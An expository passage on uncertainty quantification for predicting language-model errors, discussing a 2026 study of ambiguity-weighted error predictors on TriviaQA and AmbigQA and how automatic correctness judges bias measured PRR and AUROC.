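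In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested whether information about ambiguity improves rejection. They trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, and weighted their outputs by the estimated probability that a question was ambiguous. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, this raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.64 to 0.76 and that of iterated prompting from 0.20 to 0.57.

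These gains may not come from better knowledge of ambiguity. On TriviaQA, the PRR was only 0.67 for semantic entropy and 0.20 for iterated prompting when a Qwen model's yes-or-no label for each question's ambiguity replaced the estimated probability. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, the ambiguity classifier, which uses more features than a single score, may also pick up signs of error. When the error predictor had all six uncertainty scores, the weighting raised the PRR only from 0.79 to 0.80.

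The low starting value for iterated prompting also conflicts with its good result on TriviaQA in the tests by Tomov and colleagues, so its performance may depend on its implementation. On AmbigQA, its PRR was only 0.01. Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA are also ambiguous.

### How the correctness judge changes the result

Checking thousands of free-text answers by hand takes too long, so another model usually judges them against reference answers. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used two automatic judges. On AmbigQA, one accepted 53% of Qwen3-14B's answers and the other 33%. For example, the first accepted "2001" where the reference was "2001 fiscal year", and the second did not. On TriviaQA, their acceptance rates were nearly the same, at 72% and 71%. The choice of judge therefore mattered more on AmbigQA, which has the ambiguous questions needed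 to test whether the two uncertainties have been separated.

Random mistakes by the judge make every uncertainty score look worse at detecting errors. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and the judge mislabels one answer in ten, regardless of the answer's uncertainty score. Nearly a third of the answers the judge marks wrong are actually right, and a score with a true AUROC of 0.90 appears to have one of only 0.77.

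Systematic grading mistakes can make a score look better than it is. Suppose the reference list for the French question includes only the ten largest cities, and the judge marks "Dijon" as wrong. Questions with many valid answers tend to have high semantic entropy, and their reference lists are the most likely to be incomplete. Entropy then appears to detect errors that the model did not make.

The marking rule can also determine whether ambiguity counts as a risk. Staliūnaitė and colleagues included a small set of yes-or-no questions, some with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. Both "yes" and "no" counted as correct for the questions with conflicting evidence, so all five language models scored 100% on them. With the true ambiguity labels, error predictors for Qwen3-14B reached a PRR of about 0.95 or higher, largely because an ambiguous question could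 not lead to an error. By contrast, almost every ambiguous question in the dataset by Goloburda and colleagues led to an error.

A tester should therefore state which answers count as correct, and have people check separate samples of the judge's decisions on questions with one answer, questions with several, and ambiguous questions. An overall agreement rate can hide the fact that a judge is accurate when the question asks for a birth year but unreliable when it asks for a French city.
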